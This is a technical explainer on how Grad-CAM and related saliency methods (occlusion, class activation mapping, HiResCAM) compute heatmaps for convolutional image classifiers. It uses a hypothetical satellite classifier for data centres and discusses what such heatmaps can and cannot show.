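# Grad-CAM heatmaps as explanations of image classifiers: computation, merging across satellite tiles, and limits as evidence

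## Convolutional classifiers, image tiles and saliency heatmaps

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM) is a method for explaining the output of an image classifier. Given an image and a class, it produces a coarse heatmap of the places that raised the score for that class. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which researchers widely use on photographs, medical scans and satellite images. People who work with satellite images often lay the heatmap over the image to check that the model reached its answer for a sensible reason. How far the heatmap supports that conclusion depends on how the network turns pixels into a score and on what the reader takes the heatmap to prove.

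The running example is a hypothetical classifier that scores small squares of satellite imagery for the class "data centre". It is mostly right, but it might be responding to cooling equipment, which is typical of data centres, or only to large pale roofs, which warehouses also have.

### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network is a stack of layers, most of which consist of filters, small grids of numbers learned in training. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes an early design that still illustrates the principle well. The input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, and the first layer has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. To apply a filter, the computer lays it over a patch of the picture, multiplies each of the patch's 147 values (7 × 7 × 3) by the matching number in the filter, and adds up the products. Then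 it shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats. The sums form a new grid, called the filter's feature map or channel. Each cell holds an activation, a number that measures how well the patch there fits the filter's pattern. The network sets negative activations to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells.

Later layers apply their filters to feature maps instead of pixels, so they combine simple patterns into complex ones. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as meshes in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. One map in the fifth layer responded to grass in the background of pictures that otherwise had little in common. The maps also shrink, and the last convolutional layer passes on 256 maps of only 6 by 6 cells. Each cell still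 corresponds to a place in the picture, but only roughly.

The final layers take these 9,216 activations as one long list and compute a single number for each class. This number is the class score, or logit. A last operation, the softmax, converts the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

It matters whether an explanation uses the class score or the probability. Suppose a tile scores 3 for "data centre" and 1 for "other", which gives "data centre" a probability of 88%. If the score for "other" drops to 0, the probability rises to 95%, even though the "data centre" score is unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used class scores to generate images typical of a class because a procedure that maximises the probability can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes.

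### What a gradient measures

The gradient of a class score is a list of rates, one for each number in the input. Each rate is the change in the score per unit of change in that number, for a very small change and with everything else fixed. Simonyan and colleagues write this as a linear approximation around a particular image $I_0$:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

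A deep network is far from linear, so the weights $w$ describe its behaviour only near $I_0$. Simonyan and colleagues took the size of the gradient at each pixel, ignoring its sign, and drew the result as a picture. The pixels that stand out are those where a small change would affect the score the most. One backward pass through the network computes the gradient for every pixel.

Because the gradient measures only the effect of small changes, it can miss features that the score depends on. Suppose that the data-centre score rises with the number of cooling fans in the tile and levels off after ten. In a tile with forty fans, dimming one fan does not change the score, and the gradient is close to zero over the entire cooling yard, even though erasing the yard would make the score collapse. Taskin, Aptoula and Ertürk (2023) make the general point in *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* that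 such local methods may misrepresent how a strongly nonlinear model behaves on inputs that differ from the image being explained.

The same calculation works for numbers inside the network. It can measure how the class score would change if one cell of one feature map rose slightly, and Grad-CAM uses such gradients to weight each feature map.

### Receptive fields

To treat a cell of a feature map as a place in the image, we need to know its receptive field, the region of pixels that can influence it. A cell in the first layer of a network with 3-by-3 filters depends on a square 3 pixels wide. A cell in a second such layer depends on 3 by 3 of those cells, and so on a square 5 pixels wide, or 7 if the first layer's filters move two pixels at a time. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, calculated receptive fields for well-known networks.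 For ResNet-50, a common choice with about fifty layers, the receptive field of a cell in the last feature maps is 483 pixels wide. That is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so in principle any pixel can influence any cell.

In practice, pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually influence the cell more than pixels at the rim, because they reach it along many more paths through the network. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in many cases the influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve. They also showed, under simplifying assumptions, that the width of the region with substantial influence grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the width of the full receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers. A cell therefore has a location in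 the sense that nearby pixels usually influence it most, but distant pixels may still matter in a given case.

### Scenes, tiles and ground resolution

The ground resolution of a satellite image is the length on the ground that one pixel covers. At a resolution of 50 centimetres, each pixel covers a square half a metre on each side. Analysts generally consider anything finer than one metre high resolution.

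A satellite scene can measure 10,000 pixels on a side, or 5 kilometres at that resolution. Shrinking it to the 224 pixels of the network above would leave each pixel covering about 22 metres, and a cooling tower would disappear. Analysts therefore usually cut the scene into tiles, small squares that the classifier handles one at a time. The stride is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring tiles. With 224-pixel tiles and a stride of 224, the scene yields 44 full tiles per row and 1,936 in all. A stride of 112 makes the tiles overlap by half and raises the number to 7,744. This takes more computation, but at least one tile then fully contains any object up to 112 pixels wide that a tile border might otherwise split. With this overlap, most points in the scene lie in four tiles and receive four heatmaps, which must be merged.

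A tile classifier predicts whether each tile belongs to a class. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists this task, which it calls chip classification, separately from object detection, which puts a box around each object, and semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. The tasks also need different labels. A person can mark a tile yes or no in a second or two, whereas tracing the outline of every building takes far longer. *Mapping Rio de Janeiro's favelas* (2025), which detected informal settlements by classifying tiles with pretrained networks, lists lower development costs than traditional methods as one advantage of the approach. However, a positive result doesn't show where in the tile the object is or what made the tile positive. People hope a heatmap will provide this information.

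### A tile classifier for data centres

The imaginary classifier works on tiles of 224 by 224 pixels at 50 centimetres per pixel, so each tile covers 112 by 112 metres. People have labelled the training tiles "data centre" or "other", without drawing outlines. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, reports in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that most features of large data centres are recognisable at a resolution of 50 centimetres or finer, though their arrangement varies a good deal from site to site.

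| Feature | Appearance from above | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building around, with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white or pale | A warehouse can have the same footprint, with only trucks and loading areas at its edges |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular clusters with large round fan openings | Air-cooled sites do not need them |
| Chillers | Box-like units, some with a grid of small fans | The small fans are distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres; water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors |
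| Substation | Open, flat concrete lot with transformers and rod-like metalwork | In hot, dry countries it may be inside a building |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in regular rows along the hall | The absence of fans sets them apart from cooling units |
| Car park | Paved area, often near the smaller administration building | Most workplaces have one |

Any of these could drive the score, alone or in combination, and it matters to an analyst which one does. *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's directory of data centres, estimates the site's power and computing capacity partly from satellite imagery and a model that infers power from cooling equipment. A classifier that responds to cooling equipment would be tracking something directly linked to what happens inside the building, while one that responds to roofs could do just as well on the training data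 and then report every distribution warehouse in a new region as a data centre.

The tiling itself may lead the network to rely on the roof. A large data hall is much wider than a 112-metre tile, so some tiles labelled "data centre" will be filled with pale roof and show no fans or transformers unless equipment stands on the roof. To classify these tiles correctly, the network has to give bare roof a high score. A coarser ground resolution would fit the hall and its cooling yard into the same tile, but it would blur the fans.

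### Saliency heatmaps and the occlusion test

A saliency heatmap is a grid of numbers laid over an image, usually in colour, in which each number represents how important that location is to the model's output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that "importance" has no rigorous mathematical definition and that the problem of assigning it is underdetermined. A tile of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has 50,176 locations and one class score, which can be divided among them in infinitely many ways. Each heatmap method therefore uses its own rule to divide the score.

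The easiest rule to understand is the occlusion test, which covers part of an image and measures how the class score changes. Zeiler and Fergus introduced it to find out whether a classifier was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. For the data-centre tile, the test would start by running the classifier on the intact tile and recording the class score. It would then cover the top left corner with a grey square 32 pixels wide, run the classifier again, and record how far the score fell. The square would move across the tile in steps of 16 pixels, row by row, with the same measurement at each position. The 169 differences, arranged by position, are the heatmap. A positive number means that covering that place lowered the score, and a negative number means that covering it raised the score.

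Zeiler and Fergus recorded the probability of the correct class instead of its score. In their picture of a Pomeranian, this probability dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. With the face hidden and a ball still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball".

The test requires many runs of the network but no gradients or access to its internals. Its weakness comes from the square used to cover part of the image. Wang and colleagues note that removing part of an input also adds something foreign to it, and either change may lower the prediction. This is a serious worry on satellite tiles, because a flat grey square looks rather like a roof or a concrete lot, and covering a car park with it might even raise the data-centre score. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues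 that fills the square with random pixel values. This removes the resemblance to a roof, but the new texture may still be unlike anything in the network's training data. The size of the square also matters. If two clusters of cooling towers are each enough to produce a high score, the test will rate neither as important when the square hides only one at a time.

### Three claims that need different evidence

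A heatmap of a data-centre tile, made by any method, might be bright over a strip of cooling towers beside the hall. People use such a heatmap to support at least three claims.

A heatmap can be read as a claim about the ground, *the object is here*, which is tested by comparing the heatmap with outlines that people have drawn. The degree of agreement is called the heatmap's localisation. Simonyan and colleagues tested their gradient maps this way in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Their method, trained on image labels alone, had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Because a saliency map may capture only the most distinctive part of an object, they used colour to extend the bright region to the rest of it. In the data-centre tile, the strip of towers is a small part of the facility, so a heatmap could fit the facility's outline badly and still describe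 the model correctly.

The claim that *this place changed the score* is about the model's response to one image. Outlines cannot support it. Evidence for it requires altering the place and measuring the score, as in the occlusion test. A heatmap's faithfulness is the degree to which it reflects what changes the score. Strong activation inside the network cannot replace this evidence. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's car pictures, the most active feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

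The claim that *the model uses this feature* is about what the model responds to in general, not only in one image. It also names a property, while the heatmap shows only a position. Wang and colleagues recall a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow there is a spurious cue, a feature that goes with the class in the training images but does not define it. A heatmap that is bright on the snow would be faithful but would localise the animal badly, and a single such map would not show whether the model depends on snow, a pale background or the absence of grass. The strip of cooling towers poses the same problem because it contains fans, a regular pattern of rectangles, a line of shadow and the edge of a large pale roof. Telling these apart requires images in which they vary separately, such as data centres with indoor cooling equipment, warehouses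 with equally large roofs, or the same tile with only the fans edited out.

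## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, class activation mapping, which works only on networks whose final layers are very simple. The older method is easier to start with because its heatmap is just a rearrangement of the sum that produces the class score.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that turn their last feature maps into class scores in two operations. Global average pooling replaces each feature map by the average of its cells. A linear layer then multiplies each average by a learned weight and adds up the products:

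$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right)$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, $Z$ is the number of cells in a map, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The layer also adds a bias $b_c$, which is the same for every image.

Averaging discards positions, so the linear layer receives no information about where in the tile a pattern occurred. But the order of the two sums makes no difference to the result. We can apply the weights at each cell first and average afterwards:

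$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}^c, \qquad M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. Each cell, divided by $Z$, is the amount that location contributed to the class score. Zhou and colleagues summed instead of averaging and set the bias to zero, which had little or no effect on classification, so the cells of their map add up exactly to the class score.

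Grad-CAM weights the same feature maps differently for each class, so each class gets its own heatmap. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues show a "dome" heatmap that is bright on the round upper part and a "palace" heatmap that is bright on the flat part below.

They also compared average pooling with max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each map. The average rises with every part of the object that activates the map, so it reflects more of the object than the maximum, which can be high because of a single part. On the GoogLeNet network, the two versions classified photographs about equally well, but the average-pooling version located objects somewhat better.

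The method can't be applied directly to the many networks that don't end this way. To apply it to such a network, Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers, added a new convolutional layer followed by pooling and a linear layer, and trained the result further on 1.3 million photographs. For VGGnet, a popular design with several layers between the last feature maps and the scores, the share of images with a wrong top prediction rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. For the older AlexNet, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. The loss of accuracy is often small, but the heatmaps describe the modified, retrained classifier instead of the original, which is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to check a classifier already in use.

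### The steps of Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) replaced the learned weights with gradients, which a program can compute without changing the network. The procedure for one tile and the class "data centre" is as follows.

1. Run the tile through the network and store the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually the last.
2. Take the class score for "data centre" and compute its gradient with respect to every cell of the stored maps. The program does this by starting the backward pass with a 1 for "data centre" and a 0 for every other class.
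3. Average the gradient over each feature map. The result is the map's channel weight.
4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight and add up the products cell by cell. This gives the signed raw map.
5. Set the negative values to zero.

In symbols, with $\alpha_k^c$ for the channel weight, $R^c$ for the signed raw map and $L^c$ for the final map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad R_{ij}^c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k, \qquad L_{ij}^c = \max(0,\, R_{ij}^c)$$

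The channel weight is the average rate at which the class score rises when one cell of the feature map rises slightly. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as a partial linearisation of the network. The network runs as usual up to the chosen layer, and a weighted sum replaces the later layers, which can be a poor approximation. If the data-centre score levels off in those later layers, as in the example of the forty fans, the fan-like feature map has a weight close to zero and the cooling yard stays dark in the heatmap.

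The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because it detects the most complex patterns while its cells still correspond to locations in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps became progressively worse at earlier layers. In the VGG-16 network, the last convolutional layer's maps are 14 by 14 cells.

Grad-CAM needs one run of the network and a backward pass through its last layers, whereas the occlusion test described earlier needed 170 runs for a single tile. The target can be a class score or any other number that the network computes by operations that have gradients. Selvaraju and colleagues also made heatmaps for image captions and for answers to questions about pictures. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for the answer "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

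### Agreement with class activation mapping

On a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM gives the same map as the older method, up to a constant factor. To see why, raise a single cell of feature map $k$ by one unit. The average of the map rises by $1/Z$, and the class score rises by $w_k^c/Z$:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $i$ or $j$. The gradient is therefore the same at every cell of the map, and averaging it changes nothing:

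$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}, \qquad R_{ij}^c = \frac{1}{Z} M_{ij}^c$$

For maps of 7 by 7 cells the constant factor is 49, and it disappears when the program stretches the heatmap to the range 0 to 1. Adding up the signed raw map over all its cells and comparing the result with the formula for the class score gives

$$\sum_{i,j} R_{ij}^c = S_c - b_c$$

The signed raw map thus divides the class score, minus the bias, among the cells without remainder.

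Many commonly used networks have this design. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. If the data-centre classifier is a standard ResNet-50, a Grad-CAM heatmap from its last convolutional layer is a class activation map without the negative values. The derivation is consistent with published results on GoogLeNet, where Wizwand's online leaderboard, *Weakly-supervised Localization on ILSVRC 2015 (val)*, lists the same error rates for both methods to two decimal places.

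The derivation also shows that such a network has the same channel weights for every tile, because these depend only on the learned weights and the number of cells. The problem with the forty fans therefore cannot arise between the last feature maps and the class score, although the earlier convolutional layers may still level off.

Each value in the signed raw map here is exactly the amount by which the class score would fall if we set every feature map to zero at that cell and left all other cells alone. Zeroing a cell this way resembles an occlusion test inside the network, but covering the matching pixels of the tile would not give the same result. The receptive fields overlap, so a grey square on the tile changes the activations of many cells.

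*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) derives the same division from game theory. The Shapley value divides a total among a group of players by giving each player the average amount the total rises when that player joins, taken over all possible orders of joining. Cai treats the cells as players and the network's output as the total. If the network ends in pooling and a linear layer, and its output is approximated by a linear function, each cell's value in the signed raw map is its Shapley value. The approximation is exact for the class score of such a network, because the score is linear in the last feature maps. This result gives a principled reason to prefer this division over the infinitely many others, but only if we accept dividing the score among the last layer's cells, whereas an analyst usually cares about objects such as fans and roofs.

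None of this holds for networks with more layers after the last feature maps. In VGG-16, the gradient varies from cell to cell within a map, and the values in a heatmap made with averaged gradients generally don't sum to any particular quantity. Draelos and Carin's variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of the average.

### A worked example with two feature maps

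Take a layer with only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, and suppose that the first responds to grids of fans and the second to lorries at loading bays:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The channel weights for "data centre" are 1 and −0.5, so fans raise the score and lorries lower it. The signed raw map is

$$R = 1 \cdot A^1 - 0.5 \cdot A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

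Its values add up to 3. If the network ends in pooling and a linear layer, this sum should equal the class score without the bias. With four cells per map, channel weights of 1 and −0.5 correspond to learned weights of 4 and −2. Both feature maps average 1.5, so the score without the bias is 4 × 1.5 − 2 × 1.5 = 3.

Setting negative values to zero gives the final map:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

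The heatmap no longer shows the evidence against the class. The lorries in the bottom right corner lowered the score by 2, but their cell is now 0, the same as the empty cell beside it, where neither feature map was active. The values therefore add up to 5 instead of 3. In the top right corner, where fans and lorries occur together, 2 units for the class and 1 unit against it had already merged into a weak positive value of 1 before this step.

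Two tiles can produce identical heatmaps even when their classifier scores have opposite signs before the bias is added. Suppose that the loading bay is much busier and the bottom right activation in the second feature map is 12 instead of 4. The signed raw map then has −6 in that corner and adds up to −1, so the score without the bias changes from positive to negative. The final map is the same as before, although the score is 4 lower.

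Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to show only features with a positive influence on the class, and because negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they used the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in photographs, keeping the negative values raised the error rate from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is a good reason to drop them when the aim is to find an object, but a weaker one when the aim is to understand the classifier. An analyst would want to know that lorries count against "data centre", because it means the classifier has learned something that separates data centres from warehouses, and only a map that keeps the negative values shows this.

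Selvaraju and colleagues recover the lost part by reversing the sign of the gradient before averaging it and leaving the other steps unchanged. They call the results counterfactual explanations, because removing the contents of the highlighted regions should make the model more confident in the class. In the example, the reversed map is zero everywhere except for a 2 in the bottom right corner.

### Logits, probabilities and rival classes

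To make a heatmap for another class, the program starts the backward pass with a 1 for that class and repeats the other steps. The feature maps stay the same and only the channel weights change. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

Grad-CAM can compute a heatmap for a class whether or not the model assigns that class a high probability. Selvaraju and colleagues altered the picture of the cat and the dog imperceptibly, so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and both animals probabilities below $10^{-16}$. The heatmaps for the two animals still highlighted the right places, which Selvaraju and colleagues take as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. But this also means a sensible heatmap for "data centre" is no evidence that the classifier labelled the tile a data centre, so an analyst should always read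 the heatmap alongside the class score.

Grad-CAM normally starts from the logit, but a program can just as well start from the probability. The choice alters what the map means. Write $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$ and $p_r$ for that of a rival class $r$. Differentiating the softmax and carrying the result through the averaging and the weighted sum gives the signed raw map for the probability:

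$$R^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{r \neq c} p_r \left( R^c - R^r \right)$$

Cai also relates the two targets. The map for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit map and each other class's logit map. With only the classes "data centre" and "other", it is the difference between their two logit maps, multiplied by $p_c(1 - p_c)$.

Suppose a pale roof raises the scores for "data centre" and "other" by 2 each. The logit map for "data centre" is correctly bright on the roof, because the roof raised that score. But the roof raised both scores equally, so it had no influence on which class won and cancels out of the probability map. An analyst who looks only at the logit map could wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on roofs to recognise data centres. Conversely, a place can be bright in the probability map only because it lowered the score for "other".

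*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an experiment that added the same term to every class score, or logit, of a network. The term depended strongly on the activations in one corner of the last feature maps. The probabilities did not change, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits became strongly distorted even though the predictions had not changed, while maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. The scores of an ordinary classifier have not been altered in this way, but training usually evaluates the network only by its probabilities, so it does not directly prevent the scores from sharing a common term.

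Using probabilities can also cause problems when the classifier is almost certain, because the factor $p_c(1 - p_c)$ is then close to zero and the gradients can become so small that rounding errors distort the map. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, but notes that Grad-CAM may do better with logits for this reason. It also mentions the logarithm of the probability as an option. By the chain rule, using the logarithm divides the map above by $p_c$, which leaves the scaled heatmap unchanged except for rounding. The logarithm therefore helps when the class has a tiny probability, but not when the classifier is almost sure of it.

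In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), methods in the class activation mapping family tended to do better when they explained probabilities, which conflicts with the advice to use logits for Grad-CAM. For a classifier with two classes, the target can instead be the "data centre" score minus the "other" score. Subtracting cancels anything the two scores have in common, and it avoids the small factor that can shrink the gradient when the target is a probability. Some yes-or-no classifiers have a single output that already represents this difference.

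### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM heatmap of 14 by 14 cells is too coarse to show individual stripes on a cat or fans on a chiller. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined it with Guided Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the image's pixels but discards negative gradients at each step where the network sets negative activations to zero. Guided Backpropagation produces a sharp picture of edges and textures that looks nearly the same for every class. The combined method, Guided Grad-CAM, enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it pixel by pixel with this picture, so that fine detail remains only where the heatmap is bright. For "tiger cat" it shows the cat's stripes, eyes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog. On a data-centre tile it might show crisp circles of fans. These circles would not establish that the classifier responds to fans, because the coarse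 heatmap selects only the region, and Guided Backpropagation would draw much the same circles for another class. Draelos and Carin recount later tests in which Guided Grad-CAM produced convincing pictures even for networks with randomised parameters.

### Localisation on ImageNet

This report cites the results of the original experiments from the third version of the *Grad-CAM* preprint, dated March 2017. A conference version followed later that year and a journal version in 2020.

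Selvaraju and colleagues tested localisation on the validation photographs of the 2015 ImageNet competition. For each photograph, they made a heatmap for the predicted class, kept the cells above 15% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The top-1 localisation error is the share of photographs for which either the most probable class or its box is wrong. For the top-5 error, the network gets five guesses, each with its own box. They compared Grad-CAM with the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues and with c-MWP, which passes a signal for the class back through the network by probabilistic rules.

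| Method and network | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| Class activation mapping, modified VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Pixel gradients, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM clearly beats the two methods that ran on the same network. Its top-1 error is only 0.69 percentage points lower than that of class activation mapping, and its top-5 error is higher. This second comparison is really between two networks, because class activation mapping can run only on the modified VGG-16, and Grad-CAM would have produced the same signed map on that network.

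Grad-CAM's small lead comes from classification errors. An image with a wrong class counts as a localisation error wherever the box lies, and the modified network used for class activation mapping gets the class wrong about three percentage points more often. Among photographs with the right class, the box was wrong for about 37.5% with Grad-CAM and about 35.7% with class activation mapping. The experiment therefore supports the conclusion that Grad-CAM locates objects about as well as the older method without changing the classifier, but it does not show that gradients give better weights.

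Another result makes it doubtful that we can learn much about the model's reasoning from localisation. Selvaraju and colleagues replaced each gradient with its absolute value, so that features that lower the class score counted as if they raised it. Although this misrepresents the role of those features, the localisation error fell from 59.65% to 58.19%. (These figures, like those for the removal of negative values, come from a simpler evaluation that used one crop of each photograph instead of ten, so the starting point is not 56.51%.) The researchers comment that the maps looked slightly worse and that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the measure barely tests whether a map can tell classes apart. Draelos and Carin reject overlap with objects as a test of explanations altogether, since a faithful heatmap may lie on a spurious cue.

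### Agreement with occlusion maps

Selvaraju and colleagues measured faithfulness by running occlusion tests on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They then calculated the rank correlation between the changes in score and the brightness of the heatmap. A rank correlation of 1 means that both methods rank the patches in the same order of importance, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

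| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion maps |
|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| Class activation mapping | 0.208 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.168 |

They concluded that Grad-CAM is more faithful to the model than all existing methods. The ranking supports that claim only for the methods in the table, and class activation mapping again required a different network. But a correlation of 0.254 is low, so on a typical photograph, many of the patches that mattered most in the occlusion test were not among the brightest in the heatmap.

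The occlusion maps may cause part of the disagreement, because they depend on the size and filling of the patch. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide for their illustrations and preferred 35 pixels as a compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. They based this choice on looks, and another size would have given a different reference. So the experiment shows only that the heatmaps agree with this particular reference somewhat better than the alternatives do, and it doesn't measure how faithful they are in absolute terms.

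### Studies with human raters

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people could tell classes apart from the visualisations. They showed 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, visualisations of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object, and asked which of the two each visualisation depicted. The test covered 90 image-class pairs and four visualisation methods, with nine ratings per visualisation. Workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%, so Guided Grad-CAM was 17 percentage points better than Guided Backpropagation but only about 11 points better than chance.

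A separate study of trust compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. For each image, 54 workers saw a visualisation from each network and rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was +1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. The workers could pick out the better network from the pictures alone, though they could do so almost as well without the Grad-CAM component. It is also unclear what they based their ratings on, since a rater who prefers pictures with a clearly recognisable object would favour VGG-16 if its pictures were tidier, whatever the network had responded to.

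Both studies used the sharp, combined pictures instead of the plain heatmaps that people usually lay over satellite images. They also used everyday photographs of things any rater can recognise, such as dogs. A rater looking at a data-centre tile may not be able to tell a chiller from a generator, and so would be less likely to notice that the classifier had responded to the wrong one.

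## What averaging the gradients loses, and variants that keep it

The gradient of the class score can differ from one cell of a feature map to the next. Grad-CAM averages these values into one channel weight and applies it to the whole map. Draelos and Carin object that a single weight can only scale the whole map or reverse its sign everywhere, so it can't strengthen the map in one place and reverse it in another, even if the network does.

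### A counterexample

Take one feature map $A$ that responds to regular rows of boxes, and let $G$ hold the gradient of the data-centre score at each of its cells:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

A row of boxes raises the score when it is in the top left corner of a tile and lowers the score when it is in the top right. A network could learn this if most such rows in the training tiles happened to be generators when they were on the left and parked lorries when they were on the right.

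The average gradient is (3 − 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this number, while HiResCAM, the alternative that Draelos and Carin propose, multiplies each activation by its own gradient:

$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{HiResCAM: } \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

In this example, Grad-CAM is brightest at the location that lowers the score. If a single linear layer follows the feature map, the score without the bias is 3 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −1. The HiResCAM values add up to −1, while the Grad-CAM values add up to 2.5.

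### Which networks have the problem

Write $g_{ij}^k$ for the gradient of the class score at one cell of feature map $k$, and $H^c$ for the signed HiResCAM map. The two signed maps differ by

$$H_{ij}^c - R_{ij}^c = \sum_k \left( g_{ij}^k - \alpha_k^c \right) A_{ij}^k$$

The difference is zero if the gradient is the same at every cell of each feature map, which depends on what the network does after the chosen layer.

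Networks that flatten their last feature maps into one long list, such as AlexNet and VGG-16, give every cell its own learned weights, so the gradient usually varies within a map. Training on randomly flipped and rotated tiles should make the weights more alike across positions, but not necessarily equal.

The gradient also varies from cell to cell at the earlier layers of practically any network, including a ResNet, because more filters follow these layers, along with steps that set negative activations to zero. A cell that feeds only into zeroed activations has a gradient of zero, while the cell beside it may have a large one.

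Averaging the gradients loses nothing at the last feature maps of a standard ResNet or DenseNet. These networks end in average pooling and one linear layer, so the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell, as derived in the previous section, and HiResCAM and Grad-CAM give the same map. If such a network produces the activations above and has a learned weight of 2, the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere. Both methods then give the map that was wrong in the counterexample, but for this network it is correct, and its values add up to 2.5, the score without the bias. An analyst cannot tell the two cases apart from the heatmap alone and has to know the network's final layers.

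The two methods agree for any target that the network computes from the pooled averages, including a probability, as long as the program stores the maps that enter the pooling. In a ResNet, these maps are the output of the last block, after the network has added the block's input and set negative values to zero. If the program instead stores the output of the last convolution inside the block, the gradient is zero at some cells and not at others, and the two methods can differ again.

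Many satellite classifiers are ResNets, and if the program uses the right layer, switching to HiResCAM will usually leave their heatmaps unchanged.

### HiResCAM

The full HiResCAM rule adds up the products over all feature maps and then removes negative values:

$$L_{ij}^{\text{HiRes}} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k g_{ij}^k A_{ij}^k\right)$$

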